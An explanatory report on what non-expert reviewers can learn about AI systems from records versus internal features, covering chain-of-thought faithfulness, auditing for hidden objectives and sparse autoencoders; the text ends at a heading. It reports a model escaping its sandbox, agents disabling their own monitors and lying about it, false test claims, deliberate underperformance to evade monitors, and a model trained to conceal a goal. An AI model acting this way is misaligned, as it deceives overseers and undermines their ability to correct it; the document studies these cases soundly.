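# Why knowledge of a neural network's internal features rarely reaches non-expert reviewers, and what those reviewers can verify

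## What a reviewer is shown and what the network computes

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic on very large sets of numbers. Developers train it instead of writing rules for its behaviour. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to what the developers want. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that examines the numbers inside neural networks to try to explain how the networks produce their outputs.

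Many of the people who must judge AI systems are officials, board members, auditors and managers who do not work in AI. In this report, a *reviewer* is anyone who must judge an AI system but has no training in machine-learning research. Reviewers usually see a record, meaning the model's stored inputs and outputs, including its calls to other software (tool calls) and any reasoning it writes out.

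### Three reviewers

An official reviewing a developer's safety report might read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which runs to about 210 pages. Most of it describes the model's behaviour: how it responded to harmful requests, how it scored on biology and hacking tests, and what it did in some 4,100 simulated investigations. About four pages cover the model's internals, and they contain sentences but no numbers from inside the network. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's internal state, produced short descriptions. An AI investigator searched them for places where the internal state seemed to differ from what the model had written. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, which people reviewed. The official sees ten patterns and two worked examples, all from an early snapshot of the model rather than the version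 on sale.

A manager who oversees a hiring model gets much less. Workday, a human-resources software company, sells a tool that compares the skills in a job posting with those in an applicant's CV. The tool reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). Those four words would look the same whether a large neural network or a simple keyword count produced them. Derek Mobley, an applicant, is suing the company and accuses its software of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). No court has found that the tools discriminate. But the judge has let the applicants sue Workday over what its own AI does, and not over screening on criteria that an employer chose. It therefore matters a good deal whether a "low"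 came from Workday's AI or the employer's criteria, and the manager can't tell which from the word alone.

The third case is a board member reviewing an incident. Anthropic's executive summary mentions that, during external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The company rates the severity as low. A board would probably get a few more paragraphs than this and perhaps a log of the commands. Its members want to know why the model did it and whether it will do it again, and both questions are hard to answer from a log of commands.

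### One prompt, step by step

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without a research background look inside language models. In its running example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

The text first has to become numbers. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). "Colosseum" takes four tokens, the last of which is "um", and the whole prompt takes about ten. An ordinary record keeps the text but not the token boundaries, which can be recovered by running the same tokenizer on the text again.

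The model then looks up a list of 8,192 numbers for each token and passes the lists through 80 layers. Each layer makes two additions to each list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in a form that, with simpler symbols, reads:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list of numbers the network holds for one token after layer ℓ while it processes a text. Such a list is called an *activation*. The term a(ℓ) comes from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, and f(ℓ) comes from a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Attention can draw only on the same token and earlier ones, so the activations at "The" contain nothing about the Colosseum. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only the last position has access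 to the entire input. In this prompt that position is the word "of".

An ordinary record contains none of the network's intermediate results. Memory is limited, so software frees it as soon as it can. Even in training, Meta's engineers had their code release intermediate results that no later step would need. While generating an answer, the software that runs a model keeps some of these results in a key-value cache to save time, but the transcript does not include the cache.

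After the last layer comes a step with the name unembedding. It multiplies the final activation, suitably rescaled, by a large table of weights and so produces one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. In symbols:

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

where W is the table of weights, LN the rescaling and L the number of the last layer. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The record keeps "Rome". The other 127,999 probabilities normally vanish, and with them the difference between a model that gave "Rome" 99 per cent and one that gave it 40.

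To produce a second token, the program appends "Rome" to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The unembedding step applies at every position, not just the last, so the network also computes a guess about what follows "The", what follows "The Col" and so on. Lincroft and colleagues observe that a chat window hides all of this and shows only the finished text.

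Anyone who has the model's weights and the exact input can run the model again and recover the discarded activations, apart from small rounding differences. This is possible only if the record identifies the version of the model and includes the whole input, with any hidden instructions that the developer or employer placed before the user's words.

### Half a billion numbers a page

The table estimates how much the record leaves out for a page of 500 words, or about 3,000 characters. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, so the page is about 760 tokens, and each token has one activation per layer. The table applies that count to two sizes of Llama 3 and to the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. K2-Horizon has its own tokenizer, so its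 row is a rougher estimate.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Activations per page | Numbers per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | about 61,000 | about 500 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | about 96,000 | about 1.6 billion |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 61 | 6,144 | about 46,000 | about 285 million |

For one page of text, a printout of the state that the 70B model passes from layer to layer would take about a million sheets, at 500 numbers to a sheet. That excludes the feed-forward network inside each layer, which works with another 28,672 numbers per token.

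The volume of numbers is a smaller problem than their being unlabeled, because a computer could search the printout. Nothing marks the 4,017th number at layer 20 as related to Rome, age, or lying, and in general no single number has a meaning that a person could look up. Researchers look for patterns across many numbers instead.

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept, such as Paris or an apology. Researchers find features with several methods, including sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks trained for this purpose. A *label* is the short description in words that a person or a model attaches to a feature. A label can be wrong or too broad even when the pattern is real. A *mechanism* is the chain of internal steps that causes an output. For the Colosseum prompt, the network might use the four pieces of the name to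 identify the building, then identify its city, then give "Rome" a high score. A list of labelled features is not a mechanism, because it doesn't show which features helped cause the output.

### Doing, holding and causing

People who discuss an AI system's conduct tend to conflate the questions of what the model did, what information it held, and what caused its output, often using the word "knew" for all three in the same sentence.

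In a coding session in Anthropic's report, a model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It produced two candidate strategies and wrote in its testing notes that "in my runs" the second one won decisively. A reviewer can tell from the record alone that this was false, because the model had no tools for running code. The record does not show whether the model held the information that no test had taken place. The verbalizer's descriptions of the activations at the words "in my runs" included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". If that description is right, the information was present while the model wrote the opposite. The description does not show why the model wrote the false sentence. The model may have picked up a habit of ending code with confident test notes, and the information about the missing test may have had no influence, or there may be a more sinister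 explanation.

A network can also hold information that doesn't appear in the record a reviewer sees. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined the activations at the last token of a prompt and found that models can encode which of two things causes the other without expressing it in their yes-or-no answers. A reviewer who saw only those answers would conclude that the models lacked the information.

Finding out what caused an answer requires changing the computation. Lincroft and colleagues ran a second prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and copied its layer 20 activation on the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run, at the same layer on the token "um". The answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This technique, activation patching, shows that the answer depended on the information in that activation. It shows this only for one place in the network and one pair of prompts, and the information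 may well be elsewhere too. Reading an activation without changing it gives weaker evidence of cause, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high in the readout at layer 10, and something the model relies on may never rank high.

The same three questions apply to the hiring manager. Suppose that a language model scores CVs and a researcher finds a feature that tracks the applicant's age. This would be unsurprising, since most CVs give dates. It would show that the model represented age, but not whether age affected any score. The board member has to be at least as careful. Anthropic's executive summary describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety checks as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". This is a claim about causes, but the summary presents it alongside findings from monitoring of the model's use, which are evidence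 about what the model did. The claim may be correct, but a reader should notice the step from behaviour to causes.

### Who gets to see what

The questions a person can investigate depend on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the usual terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *Black-box access* lets a person send inputs to the system and analyse its outputs, and nothing more. *White-box access* is full access to the system, including its weights and activations and the ability to train it further. *Access to development documents*, which they call outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, code and internal test results. Some access falls between black-box and white-box, such as a service that returns token probabilities along with the text.

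The official with the safety report has some access to development documents, but is several steps removed from them. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor learns less from a high-level summary than from full documentation from training and testing. The hiring manager has black-box access at best, and also knows the employer's own settings. The board member may have only the record, with no way to try a different input.

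More access alone would not let reviewers understand what a network computes. The K2-Horizon team has published its models' weights, 380 checkpoints (saved versions of the models) from different stages of training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. Any reviewer with enough disk space can download all of this and still be unable to say why one of the models gave a particular answer.

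Getting from a network's activations to a reviewer's decision takes a series of conversions. Researchers find a feature in an activation, a person or a model labels it, and experiments link features into a mechanism. Somebody then explains the mechanism in words. The reviewer understands the explanation, well or badly, and reaches a verdict based on that understanding. Some tools skip steps. Anthropic's verbalizer, for example, converts activations directly into sentences, without identifying features, labeling them or testing a mechanism. Each conversion can lose information or introduce something false, and the reviewer is normally present only for the last two.

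## What a record of inputs and outputs can establish

A complete record shows what a system did, how often and under which conditions, and reviewers can read it without knowing about features or mechanisms. A hiring manager can count how many applicants in each age group got a "low". A board member can establish which command exploited the sandbox and when it ran. An official can compare two models on the same work, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

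### What a clean run is worth

Counts can support firm conclusions even when the count is zero. Take a system that fails with the same probability p in every test, and suppose that the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer wants to know the largest p that is still believable after n clean tests. By convention, that is the p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

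(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A reviewer who sees no failures in n runs can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 runs, that bound is 0.1 per cent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 runs.

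The derivation assumes nothing about how the system works, so it holds equally well for a neural network, a keyword filter or a clerk. In a system used a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent still means 1,000 failures a day, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs. If all of the roughly 4,100 simulated investigations in Anthropic's report had come out clean, the bound on the failure rate would have been about 0.07 per cent, and it would have applied only to situations like the simulated ones.

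### When the bound lapses

In practice, the most important condition is that new inputs resemble the ones tested. Suppose a hiring manager tests a model on 3,000 applications drawn at random from last year's and finds no failures. The resulting bound on the failure rate covers applications like last year's. If applicants start writing their CVs with a new AI tool, or the employer starts hiring in another country, the manager has no bound for the new applications until somebody tests those.

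Failures also tend to cluster on particular prompts. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation script. The model misstated the range of one function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A tester who happened to use neutral names would have thought well of the model. Repeated runs of the same prompt are therefore not independent tests. If failures depend mainly on the prompt, 100 prompts run 30 times each amount to roughly 100 tests rather than 3,000, and the bound is 3 per cent.

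Short tests can miss failures that take time to develop, so even thousands of ten-minute tests are weak evidence about an agent that works for two days. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found a model retained its instructions less reliably in long sessions, and that the company argued tests are more useful when they match the environments and durations of real use.

The model may also act differently because it is being tested. Its failure rate in tests can then differ from its failure rate in use, and no amount of evidence about one puts a bound on the other. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a test scenario may look artificial and draw a different response. But current models can also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on evaluations on purpose without being detected. Researchers have begun to look inside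 models for awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the text they produce.

Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. If a check catches only a share d of them, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(d · n)

If a check catches only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. Missed failures also affect the comparison of Astra with Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect weaker detection. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade, and its other evaluations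 also favoured Astra, so the improvement is probably real, though misbehaviour may have fallen by less than half.

Casper and colleagues describe several more limits of black-box access. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they choose by rules of thumb, which biases the results. Random sampling doesn't solve this when an attacker picks the inputs. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour, may respond to one phrase in billions, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase will almost never find it by chance. An auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell the model apart from the filters around it, so a clean result may come from a filter that the developer later loosens. A developer who knows the test cases can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

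While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that checking inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Source code is a poor guide to a neural network because the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that is a reason to give auditors the weights and training data as well as the code.

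### An act on record and a missing reason

Even a full and accurate record may lack what the reviewer most wants to know. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that two of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had weakened the systems that watch them for misbehaviour. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team while making a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. The other agent removed its monitor while migrating a program, to match another program it was using as a template, and then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

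These facts are undisputed. OpenAI could identify the instructions, the acts and the false denial, and could see that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. The agents may have been overzealous in following instructions, or they may have a particular tendency to evade monitoring, but the company told reporters that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

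The two readings call for different remedies. An overzealous agent would presumably remove a spell-checker as readily as a monitor, and clearer instructions should help. If the agent tends to evade monitoring, clearer instructions might only change its excuse. A board deciding whether to keep using the agents would want to know which kind it had.

OpenAI has complete white-box access to its own models, but that access alone did not reveal the reason. The company says it will next build evaluations that test whether its models tend to evade monitoring. These evaluations are meant to produce better records, from tests where the two readings predict different results.

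### How much the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the record often includes this text, which researchers call the *chain of thought*. A model produces it token by token, like any other output, and nothing in that process guarantees that it mentions what led to the answer, even when it reads like an explanation.

Researchers often measure the omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer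 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. It also varied by kind of hint, from 35.5 per cent when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation to 79.4 per cent when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on how the checking is done. Young's 69.7 per cent comes from one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4. A keyword search backed by a panel of three other models gave 82.6 per cent for the same cases, and ranked the model Qwen3.5-27B first instead of seventh. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that such figures are not comparable across studies that use different classifiers. For instance, Chen and colleagues reported 39 per cent for the model DeepSeek-R1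 in 2025 (and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), while Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 a year later. The difference does not show progress, because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Which text the reviewer gets also matters. *Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both separate the reasoning from the final answer. In the latter's sample of 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the model, the model acknowledged the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer 55.4 per cent of the time, and in neither 11.8 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final answer would miss both groups.

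Planted hints are crude, and a model may mention them because they are odd. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compared two ways of giving seven models the same irrelevant detail. In one version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the other, the prompt only included the detail, such as a passing remark that one airline had drawn criticism over its labour practices. An AI monitor then read the model's reasoning. Its job was easier than that of most reviewers, because Duzan and Stickland told it exactly which detail to look for. The table gives the share of changed answers, or of changed ratings, in which the monitor found the influence. The last column shows the results when the prompt also told the model to concentrate on relevant factors, as a careful developer might.

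| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | Detail merely present | Merely present, with an instruction to focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, CVs, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% (six models); 75% (Grok 3 Mini) | not tested |
| Choice of software library when coding | 94% | 93% | 57% |

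The models were bad at hiding information on request because the instruction to hide it tended to appear in their reasoning. Their reasoning revealed much less about influences that nobody had drawn attention to. The last column should worry the hiring manager in particular, because a sensible precaution against bias mostly removed the evidence of it. When the models were told to focus on substance in rating CVs, detection fell from 46 to 9 per cent of the ratings that shifted. For everyday choices, the same instruction barely reduced how often the detail changed the answer.

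At these detection rates, clean transcripts establish much less than the simple rule suggests. If reading the reasoning catches 16 per cent of cases, the formula for imperfect checks gives an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on the rate of improper influence after 3,000 clean transcripts. If it catches only 5 per cent, the bound is 2 per cent, twenty times the figure from the simple rule.

Sometimes the undisclosed influence comes from the model's own preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate stayed under 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while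 repeating that it was giving its honest best estimate. This account comes from a summary of its reasoning, which is all that users of some commercial models can see. A Qwen model in the same experiment wrote openly that it should aim for the number that helped the good cause. In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. Many of the biases were small, and GPT models showed none on the bubble question. But a reader who believed Claude's statements would have thought the estimates were neutral.

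In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. When Claude Sonnet 4 decided on loans, a single sentence giving the applicant a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them when it approved. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect from inputs and outputs alone, by comparing applications that differed in one respect, so this method can reveal an influence that a model's stated reasoning omits.

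METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) defends reading a model's written reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI systems, treats the text as a scratchpad rather than a report to the reader. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing things down, its working has to appear in the text, and analysts can use it even if it leaves out some influences. Duzan and Stickland found partial support for this. When they rewrote the irrelevant details as chains of facts scattered through the prompt, so that a model had to reason its way to the connection, detection in the everyday choices rose from 12 to 51 per cent, which still left about half of the changed answers unexplained. Most models had to write something down once the chains reached six links, but the strongest did not until 15, which suggests that more capable models will be able to leave more unwritten.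 *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also reports monitoring failures on tasks that required written reasoning, in models of up to 31 billion parameters.

A model's written reasoning can also describe steps that the model did not take. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation leading to 4. An analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would produce 4.

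If an agent writes that it will switch off the alerts so that nobody notices, a reviewer has a strong reason to investigate, but the reviewer learns little from the absence of such a statement.

### Four teams and a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of how far investigators can get with records and what they need beyond them. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to have an objective that they knew and the investigators did not. The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They taught the model that the biases were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence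 that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate behaviors. They also trained it never to admit that it had this aim.

Four teams of researchers then investigated, with different degrees of access to the model and its data. Only three could search a sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

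The conversations alone contained many clues, but a team could collect dozens of them without seeing what connected them. The model included chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when an auditor asked why, replied that it added depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the start of its reply to look like private notes on what not to mention, it sometimes continued with a note to avoid mentioning reward models.

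The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the 52 biases. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder to search the model's features, which led it to the documents. Anthropic later found the same documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI systems with worrying behaviour. Features were more useful for the harder question of why the model put chocolate in a recipe. Features connected with scorers' biases were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause it to add chocolate. A search of the training data for similar recipes found recipes but nothing about the biases.

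Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and real training data may not contain a convenient set of documents that explains the model's behaviour. Within those limits, the result supports giving reviewers access to development documents. The teams that understood the model did so mainly by reading its training data, which a patient reviewer without a research background could also do with the files and a search tool.

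### Do reviewers need the mechanism?

It can be argued that records can never be enough. Reviewers want to know about untested cases, and two mechanisms can agree on every tested case but differ on the others. On this argument, reviewers need to know the mechanism.

Many reviews concern how a system will behave in the future, but some concern only what it has already done. A board deciding whether to keep an agent needs to know how it will behave next month. A court may instead need to decide whether a hiring tool rejected older applicants at a higher rate last year, and a good record of the tool's inputs and outputs could answer that question.

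The claim about mechanisms is hard to dispute, because for any finite set of tests, one can describe two mechanisms that give the same results on all of them but different results on the next. Gemma's error with the animation script is an example. On the original script, a model that cannot do the arithmetic and a model misled by the words "max" and "min" would both give the wrong range. Their answers would differ only after somebody changed the names.

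A record of inputs and outputs cannot settle untested cases with certainty. But if the tests are drawn at random from real use, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, whichever mechanism is at work. That bound is not enough when there are new kinds of input, attackers who choose their inputs, models that respond differently to tests, or disasters so rare that no one can run enough trials. Many of the decisions that worry officials involve these cases.

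Claims about mechanisms also depend on inference from tested cases to untested ones. Researchers establish a mechanism with experiments on particular prompts, then assume that the network works the same way on others. Lincroft and colleagues' Colosseum experiment, for instance, used a single pair. A widely tested mechanism can justify more confidence about new cases than a list of outputs can, just as an engineer learns more about a bridge from knowing how it carries its load than from a list of the lorries that have crossed it.

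The final step of the argument, which concludes from the limits of records that the mechanism must be known, is the weakest. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970 and metformin for type 2 diabetes in 1994 because trials in patients had shown that they worked, and researchers still disagree about how either drug does so. Requiring a known mechanism would have denied patients effective treatment for decades.

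Still, the comparison makes AI testing look more reliable than it is. Unlike a pill, a model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Lithium is also the same substance it was in 1970, while developers replace their models within months and each replacement needs new tests. Thalidomide shows the danger of untested cases. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, but nobody had tested it properly in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A trial or animal study of its effects in pregnancy would have prevented this, as would keeping the drug from pregnant women until one was done. Neither required knowing the drug's mechanism, which scientists were still working out half a century later.

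Employers, patients and courts rely on human judgement every day without inspecting anyone's neurons, even though people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked whether the position had influenced them, almost all said no. The models in Duzan and Stickland's multiple-choice test similarly followed the position of earlier answers without mentioning it.

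Opacity alone can't disqualify a decision-maker, because we hire people without being able to inspect how they think. But we have background knowledge about people that we lack about AI systems. We know roughly what tempts, tires and frightens a loan officer because we are human too, and we know that a loan officer who cheats can lose a job or go to prison. Hiring managers also have different prejudices, which partly cancel out, whereas employers who use the same model all get the same prejudice. These differences justify asking for more evidence about a model than about a person, but they don't show that the extra evidence has to come from the model's internal features.

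### Three views on looking inside

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and so cannot predict or rule out tendencies such as deception from the design. Behavioural tests are a poor way to catch a system that has learned to hide things. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power before it led to harm, and he set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems by 2027. He also points out that opacity rules out some uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions that lenders must by law be able to explain.

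His argument best supports more research. A working scan would supply the evidence about rare or concealed behaviour that records lack. But reviewers have to decide now, and current tools cannot yet provide that evidence. When Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for reading activations, it was no better at judging which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour than it had been with the transcript alone. Even if a scan were perfect, most officials would receive its results as an expert's summary and would have to decide whether to believe the expert.

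Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott take nearly the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of effort to trace networks' behaviour to small internal parts have produced little of practical use, and that the reason is fundamental. The behaviour of a complex system, such as a brain, the weather or a large network, arises from an enormous number of weak interactions, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns across the whole network.

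One can accept all of this about complete explanations and still want partial ones. The hiring manager doesn't need a full account of the model to learn whether the applicant's age changed a score, and the answer might depend on a mechanism that can be described in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to only one way of examining a model's internals. Their preferred method also works on activations, so their argument doesn't support reviewers who would rather not examine the internals at all.

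Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of models, doubts that either inspecting internals or testing behaviour is reliable alone. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current tools for inspecting internals miss features and introduce errors, so failing to find deception does not show that it is absent. Black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, can also miss deception, because a capable deceptive model could behave well whenever it detected a likely test. He recommends using both methods because each catches some of what the other misses.

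Combining checks helps only to the extent that they miss different models. Suppose that black-box testing misses 20 per cent of deceptive models and an internal check also misses 20 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of deceptive models get past both. If both checks miss the same models, the figure is still 20 per cent, and the second check has added work and confidence without making anyone safer. To find out how much the misses overlap, researchers would need to run both kinds of check on many models with known hidden objectives, and the auditing game had only one model.

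## How internal features are found and named

In Anthropic's auditing experiment, the fastest team found the crucial documents by searching a list of labelled features. To make such a list, one program splits a model's activations into features and another labels each one in words. A reviewer who is told that "the deception feature stayed inactive" depends on both programs but usually sees only the label.

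### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a reviewer can't read the network by matching each neuron to one concept, such as Rome or apologies. A neuron here means one of the numbers inside a layer's feed-forward network. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and scored each description from 0 to 1 by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

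The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, and the same neurons belong to many combinations. The overlap does little harm because any one passage involves only a few concepts.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three concepts. Paris sets the neurons to (1, 0), an apology sets them to (0, 1), and algebra sets them to (0.71, 0.71). Someone who watches only the first neuron and sees 0.71 can't tell algebra from a faint mention of Paris. Even with both neurons, (0.71, 0.71) could mean either algebra or a combination of Paris and an apology, each at strength 0.71. Algebra alone is more likely, because most concepts are absent from most texts.

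### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* likewise uses only a few concepts at a time to describe the activity of thousands of neurons. Researchers train this small network on the activations from one layer of a model. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the activation from that list.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Each autoencoder converted these numbers into a longer list, or code, with 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 were typically above zero for any one token. Training each autoencoder on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

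The first step, encoding, is

z = ReLU(E · h + b)

Here h is the activation, E is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and z is the code. Each row of E works as a detector that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a detector below its threshold contributes nothing.

The second step, decoding, is

ĥ = D · z + c

Each column of D is a pattern across all 2,304 numbers. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry in the code, then adds up the results and another list of offsets, c, to get the reconstruction, ĥ. Researchers use "feature 1,943" to mean entry 1,943 of the code and its matching column.

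Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the tokens:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second is the sum of the code's m entries, so it penalises the use of features. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ were zero, the code could use thousands of features for every token and would be no easier to read than the activation, while a very large λ would make the total smallest when every entry of the code is zero.

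In the example with two neurons, both readings rebuild (0.71, 0.71) perfectly, so the first term is zero either way. Algebra alone adds 1 × λ to the loss, while Paris plus an apology adds 1.42 × λ, so training favours algebra. (Developers normally fix the length of each column. Otherwise the code could shrink and the columns grow to compensate, which would make the second term meaningless.)

Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep a set number of the largest entries and zero the rest, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature. All of these designs are trained to reconstruct the input accurately from few features. Researchers hope that these features match the concepts the network uses, but the loss does not measure whether they do, and training produces features with numbers rather than names.

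### From a number to a label

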